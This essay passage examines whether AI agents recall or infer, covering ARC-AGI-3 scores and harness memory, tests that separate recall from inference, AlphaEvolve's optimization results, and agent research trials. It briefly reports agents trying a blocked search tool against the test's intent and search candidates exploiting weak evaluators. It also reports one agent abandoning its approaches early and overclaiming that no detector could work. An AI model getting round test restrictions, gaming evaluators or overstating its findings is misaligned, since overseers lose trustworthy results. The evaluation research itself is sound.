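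The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself, which doesn't require a human comparison. Each model produced an example or deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, o3-mini 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. The latter two reason at length before they answer, so this form of inconsistency may have been fading already in 2025. But o3-mini scored 0.66 on a similar scale in another test, where it wrote questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its answers.

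#### The same mistakes at the command line

An agent can fail a terminal task because it lacks knowledge, executes poorly or doesn't check its work adequately. The TerminalWorld agent that confused a file with a build target could probably have explained the difference, so its mistake was in execution. The early agent that accepted negative amplitudes didn't check its results adequately.

The agent that assembled a DjVu file by hand is harder to classify. It knew the format's binary structure, which few people know, and it may well have known that tools for the job exist. It didn't look for them, and training it on more manuals would not have changed that.

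In most failed TerminalWorld runs, the agent had a reasonable plan but got a detail wrong, which suggests that lack of general knowledge wasn't usually the problem. The transcripts don't show how often the agent knew the correct detail and ignored it, because a wrong command looks much the same whether or not the agent knew it.

### Games without instructions

Remembered facts should help least in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose designers tried to make such facts useless. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what the controls do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and assume only what *ARC-AGI-3* calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it was kept only if at least two of them completed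 every level the first time they played.

The score rewards exploring efficiently. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions for a level and the agent needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing only the first three as efficiently as a person earns 40%:

(1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 0.40

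An agent can reason and calculate between actions without penalty, even for an hour about one move, but it loses points if it tries every button to see what happens.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the figures first published that month, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. In the paper's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto's July commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists the models that came next, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September result.

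| Model | Score with the foundation's own harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

#### What the model keeps between moves

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness on the same day. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but the gap between harnesses is large even when the setting is the same. At the low setting, the model scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's memory management. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%.

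GPT-6 Astra could therefore work out the rules of nearly all the games. In the standard harness, it failed mostly because it lost track of what it had worked out or never wrote it down. An agent can also fail to use what it knows in this way, and better memory in the harness can fix that without teaching the model anything about the game.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarized old context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI says its scores tripled, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so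 the two figures may come from different sets of games.

The choice of games explains part of another discrepancy. Rodionov reported about 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but he used the 25 public games. The foundation made these easier than the 110 private ones, and developers can train on them. His agent could also write programs and keep files, which the official harness doesn't allow.

#### Practice with similar games

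A model is unlikely to remember solutions to the private games, because they are not public and the foundation designed them to differ from the public ones. But a model could still have been trained on games of the same general kind, and Claude Opus 5 was Anthropic's first model released after the format was published. The foundation attributes Claude Opus 5's lead to better reasoning.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports evidence that Claude Opus 5 may rely on remembered rules in some puzzle games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved much less over Claude Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common rules, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it had not discovered them by exploring. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks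 the pattern fits training on this type of game, though his test can't show what Anthropic used in training.

GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain by practice alone. With OpenAI's memory management, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In another setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added the rules for combat and then the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what the game showed. Practice may have taught it to work this way, but it still had to learn each game's rules from the game itself.

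Results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the strong view that agents only repeat what they remember. By September 2026, at least one model could explore an unfamiliar system, form an explanation, test it and act on it, with almost no help from remembered facts about that system. The results are compatible with a weaker view, that agents learn how to explore during training and do it best on problems that resemble their training.

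### From a game to an operating system

An agent that repairs a computer also has to learn how something works by acting on it, remember what it has ruled out and revise a wrong explanation. Memory management should have the same effect here, since a long search for a fault produces far more text than fits in a model's context window, and a harness that discards the agent's reasoning will make it repeat tests. Using few actions also matters when each test requires a cold start or risks damaging a disk.

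Several conditions make the games easier than a computer:

- The rules are fixed and the same action always has the same effect, so one trial can settle a question. An intermittent fault may need dozens.
- Nothing changes until the player acts, whereas services on a computer keep running while the agent thinks.
- There are at most seven kinds of action, and the player can undo a move or restart a level. A shell accepts an unlimited variety of commands, some of which nobody can reverse.
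- The game announces when the player has won. A repaired computer may look just like one with a hidden fault.
- People have already solved every game, usually within minutes, so the player knows that a solution exists.

ARC Prize itself warns that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

The games are harder in one respect, because a model can't use the knowledge that makes an operating system manageable. It already knows what a log is, where Linux keeps it and what most error messages mean. A model's ability in the games can't be used to predict its pass rate on computers, or vice versa. For instance, Rodionov's stop-and-report instruction helped consistently only in the games.

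### Tests that would separate recall from inference

To test whether an agent relies on recall, researchers must give it a computer task where the answer it remembers is wrong, or where it has no answer to remember. The computer must still contain what the agent needs to solve the task.

A tester can rename commands, swap the meaning of their options and rewrite the help text to match. Commands typed from memory will then fail, but an agent can still succeed by reading the help text. Terminal-Bench's custom encryption tool is a small example. Unfamiliar names also cause people to make mistakes, so the test needs a condition in which the agent receives a list of the changes. Suppose an agent repairs 80 of 100 faults on a normal system, 74 on the altered system with the list and 60 without it. Of the 20 lost repairs, 6 come from working with unfamiliar commands and 14 from failing to find out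 what had changed.

**Matched faults.** Two faults can produce the same symptom and the same error message, like the wrong file permissions and the new security setting in the photo gallery example. The tester chooses one at random and allows a single repair. An agent that always guesses will be right half the time, and one that always runs the separating test will be right nearly every time. If *t* is the share of runs in which the agent investigates properly, its pass rate is

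*t* + (1 − *t*) / 2

so a pass rate of 80% implies that it investigated in about 60% of runs. Allowing only one repair is important, because an agent that guessed wrong could otherwise just try the other fix.

New software versions can show whether an agent relies on its memory or on the manual, without any artificial changes. If a program changes a default or renames a setting after the model's training has ended, old advice becomes wrong, but the manual on the machine is right. Researchers can then run the same task on the old and new versions and compare the results. However, developers often discuss such changes in public months ahead, so a model trained before the release may already have learned about them.

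A model can't remember the fix for a bug found after its training ended. A lower pass rate on newer bugs might therefore mean that the model was recalling fixes for the older ones, but it might also mean that the newer bugs are harder. Comparing two models whose training ended at different times helps separate these explanations. Suppose model A's training ended in January and model B's in July. Only B could have read the fixes for bugs found in the spring, and neither could have read the fixes for bugs found in the autumn. If B leads A by 10 points on the autumn bugs and by 18 on the spring bugs, recall probably accounts for about 8 points of B's lead on the spring bugs, as long as difficulty affects both models alike.

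A new fault can be nearly the same as an old one. The ARC-AGI-3 designers checked for this kind of similarity between games by testing whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than separate programs for both. If it could, they judged the games too similar. Someone building a set of faults could compare repair scripts in the same way. If an old script fixes a new fault after a few names are changed, the new fault mostly tests memory.

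All these tests also work only if the agent can't look up the answer, which is hard to guarantee. Rodionov hid the names of the games, blocked the agent's internet access apart from the model service and switched off Codex's web search. He overlooked a second search tool, which the agent tried to use in 15 of 8,424 runs. He found the attempts in the logs and discarded the five sets of results that contained them.

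## Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems seem like the ideal test of whether agents can work something out, because an agent can't recall a fix that nobody has found. Solving them is also the strictest sense of solving open problems. Among the field cases, the faults on Axboe's and Torvalds's computers came closest to being problems nobody had solved, and an expert worked alongside the agent in both. A controlled test would need many such problems, which are hard to collect and grade.

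### Why unsolved problems make awkward tests

Open problems have no reference answer, so graders can use only those whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as writing a faster program. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems in mathematics don't have this form, and that the checks can go wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from an earlier collection because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in that collection can't be solved in the required form, so an agent may fail because no such solution exists.

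The difficulty of an open problem is also unknown. It may be open because many specialists have failed to solve it, or because nobody has spent much time on it. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems of both kinds. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs them on a website, says that many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only a small change to a well-known technique. Similarly, a crash in a program with few users may be unsolved because none of them has looked into it.

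Finally, someone may have already solved the problem without anyone noticing. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom started his catalog because he had trouble telling solved problems from neglected ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead done a useful literature search. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an anonymous briefing, it had found ten existing papers and no new proofs.

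### When the machine can measure the result

Performance problems avoid much of this trouble. Nobody knows the best way to distribute work among a million processors, but anyone with the right equipment can run two methods and see which wastes less. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes research on computer systems particularly suitable for AI.

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

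1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier versions from its database and puts them in a prompt together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and measures the result. It can start with small, quick tests to eliminate bad candidates cheaply.
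5. AlphaEvolve stores the new version and its score, then returns to the second step. It keeps a variety of good programs, so that the search doesn't get stuck refining a single idea.

This is an agent only in a loose sense, because a fixed program decides what to run and when. The model contributes the ideas.

#### Scheduling in Google's data centers

Google uses a system called Borg to assign jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has idle processors, or the reverse, the leftover capacity is "stranded" because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing rule for choosing among machines with enough room. Google's engineers described the task as a packing problem in two quantities, processors and memory, and scored each candidate rule in a simulator using records of past jobs.

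The rule that AlphaEvolve found fits on one line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, other considerations aside. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favors machines on which the job uses both resources in proportion. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, even though it has more room. If the job went there, it would leave 56 GB of memory with only 2 processors to use it.

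The engineers then tested the rule on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not seen. It beat the old rule, and they introduced it throughout Google's data centers. Measurements there agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) said in May that the rule had been in use for over a year. These are the company's own figures, but they come from real machines and compare the rule with one that Google was already using.

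The engineers had chosen a part of the system where a bad rule would do little harm. Such a rule could have wasted resources, but it could not have sent jobs to machines without room for them, because Borg had already excluded those machines.

#### Gains on other systems

AlphaEvolve also worked on a program that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. This time the evaluator measured running time on the actual chips. AlphaEvolve found a way of dividing up the matrices that made the program 23% faster on average than the experts' method did, and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. On another task, it removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but Google's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so not every improvement AlphaEvolve finds would otherwise have been missed.

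Novikov and colleagues made a comparison that was missing from the earlier studies of feedback. On two mathematical tasks, they gave the same amount of computation to the full cycle and to a version in which the model always started from the original program. The full cycle did better. Since the evaluator scored the candidates in both cases, the advantage came from building on earlier results and not just from having more attempts.

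Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on the same ideas. One problem involved AI models made of many specialized parts, called experts, spread over several processors. Some experts get more work than others, so a program has to keep redistributing them. OpenEvolve found a method five times as fast as the best known one. Another problem was to run jobs on spare cloud capacity, which is cheap but which the provider can take back at any time. OpenEvolve's solution saved roughly 30% more than an algorithm developed by human experts. In most of the case studies, the solutions matched or beat the best human designs within hours and for at most tens of dollars, using models that are now obsolete.

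Most of these evaluations ran in simulators, which are faster than real systems but omit some of their details. If a simulator ignored the time it takes to move a job, the search might select a rule that moves jobs constantly. The risk of false passes also grows with the number of candidates, because each one might happen to exploit a weakness in the evaluator. Google's scheduling result is stronger evidence than a gain shown only in a simulator, because the company checked it on real machines.

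People framed the problems and built the evaluators in all these projects. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students, who spent about 40% of their research time designing and evaluating algorithms. Their approach automates that work, but the students still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator, and write the paper.

Google DeepMind's post *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the AlphaEvolve system reduced the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage by 20%. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, when similar work had previously taken people months. The post covers only selected successes, so it gives no failure rate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to programs that compute on encrypted data, but a human programmer still supplies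 the instructions, the initial code and the evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives the model more of the work by having persistent agents design and run experiments.

#### Faster training code

Anthropic asks every new model to make the same code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

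If the original code took 52 minutes, the older model would have cut that to about 17 minutes, the person to 13 and the newer model to one. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the 52-fold speedup, which depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't mean that real training became 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, though all the results are self-reported. They also don't show how much faster a person could have made the code with a week instead of a day.

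Anthropic also tried agents on an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share of a performance gap it closed, where 100% meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the question and the scoring method. The agents solved the problem as scored, but it was easier than the one the researchers cared about, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

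### Research without a ready score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers, without using a score. They asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a submission to a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

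The original authors already had their own answers, so strictly speaking these problems were unfamiliar rather than unsolved. Those answers made expert grading possible. The agents could not have found the answers in their training data or on the internet, and had no indication when they were getting closer.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had a Linux virtual machine, internet access, $3,000 for model usage, and additional credit for experiments on graphics processors. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension. The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers repaired a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the research.

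The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too quickly. In the project on changed data, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the desired kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that nothing else would succeed.

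The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This time, a program restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new review of its paper, which is more helpful than just telling it to keep going. The agent still made no original contribution before it ran out of money after about two days, so a lack of persistence does not explain this failure.

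The study covered only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Several of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But both models showed similar weaknesses, and the reviewers objected to basic matters such as the choice of data. I think the study is good evidence that these agents were much better at carrying out experiments than at designing them, but weak evidence about how often agents would fail at research in general.

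### Sixty-eight open problems and a fixed budget

Success is less ambiguous in mathematics. Before the test runs, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave each model one attempt at every conjecture, with no human guidance and limits of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

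GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. At $300 per problem, attempting all 68 would cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution with the failures included. There is no comparable figure for the field cases.

The model can solve more of the problems than its low score suggests. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved three more in extra attempts, some with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. They were produced outside the benchmark's fixed conditions, so they can't be added to its score.

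The agents used their shell to calculate and check proofs, not to investigate the computer. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can solve some previously unsolved problems, but not that it can find the cause of a fault on a particular machine.

### Are the solved problems easy in retrospect?

People often object that AI solves only problems that turn out to have been easy. Once the solution is public, experts often recognize a familiar technique and say that anyone in the field could have tried it. On this view, the model's main advantage is that it tries known methods on problems people have neglected.

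The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI announced ten results, people got older models to reproduce at least one of them in an ordinary chat. He suggests that the barrier is often just asking the right question. Bloom's description of the obscure Erdős problems fits this well. If he is right, some of the credit belongs to whoever picked the problems.

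But a problem is easier once people know it has been solved, because they know that a solution exists, which methods are worth trying, and often whether the conjecture is true. One of the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled within the budget concerns networks that are almost "bipartite", meaning that their points nearly split into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of example existed. The model proved that it doesn't, with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call elementary. Each step may be easy to follow, but a mathematician who trusted Erdős's guess would have looked for an example instead of a proof that none exists.

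A short solution can be hard to find. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, one of the three that GPT-6 Astra solved in the extra attempts, had been open since 1962 despite much work on special cases, yet its new proof is surprisingly short. Axboe fixed QEMU by adding a single instruction, which the developers who knew the code best hadn't realized was needed. Google's new scheduling rule has four terms, but the company's engineers had been using a worse rule.

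Better evidence of a problem's difficulty comes from what people recorded before the answer was known, such as how many competent people had tried it or what experts expected. A model's success rate over repeated attempts also helps. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem about nearly bipartite networks in all six attempts but the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three, so the conjecture was probably harder for this model, even if its proof looks simple now.

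To guard against hindsight bias, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors before sharing the results. The typical respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

The objection is strongest for neglected problems. Fixing a fault that nobody had investigated may be very useful to the computer's owner, but it is weak evidence that an agent can succeed where experts have failed.

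### A better score and an unknown cause

The successes with AlphaEvolve and the training code were all searches for a better score, where an evaluator can detect partial progress. A scheduling rule that saves 0.3%, for example, is a useful step toward one that saves 0.7%. Diagnosing a fault is different. If a black screen has ten possible causes and someone rules out nine, they have made progress, but measuring the screen won't show it because the screen is still black. The evidence of progress is which causes the tests have excluded.

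Optimizing the symptom can also hide the cause. Axboe's slow disk was easy to measure because a test took about 26 seconds when it should have taken about one. A search like AlphaEvolve's, if used to reduce that time, might have made QEMU's main loop wake up every millisecond to look for new requests. The test would then have run about as fast as with Axboe's repair, but QEMU would have wasted processor time on the checks, and the missing wake-up call that caused the delay would not have been added. An evaluator that also measured idle processor use would reject this change, but its author would have to think of including that measurement.

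Some faults take too long to measure for trial and error to work. A single repair for the laptop's wireless dropouts takes about nine days to test, so testing 1,000 candidates would take almost 25 years on one laptop, or three months on 100 identical ones. An agent has to find a cause with an effect it can observe sooner, such as an error message that appears whenever the wireless chip enters a power-saving mode.

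The two kinds of task are more alike when a fault recurs quickly and has few possible causes. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two or three days for a person. The company chose this single success, but it is a clear case of an agent finding an unknown cause on a live system. Each test gave a yes-or-no result, much as Schaller's comparison of USB recordings gave his agent a list of differences to work through.

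In less orderly investigations, the hard part is choosing the next test. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Someone in the middle of a search doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so these figures don't show that the model would have led the whole investigation better than the researcher.
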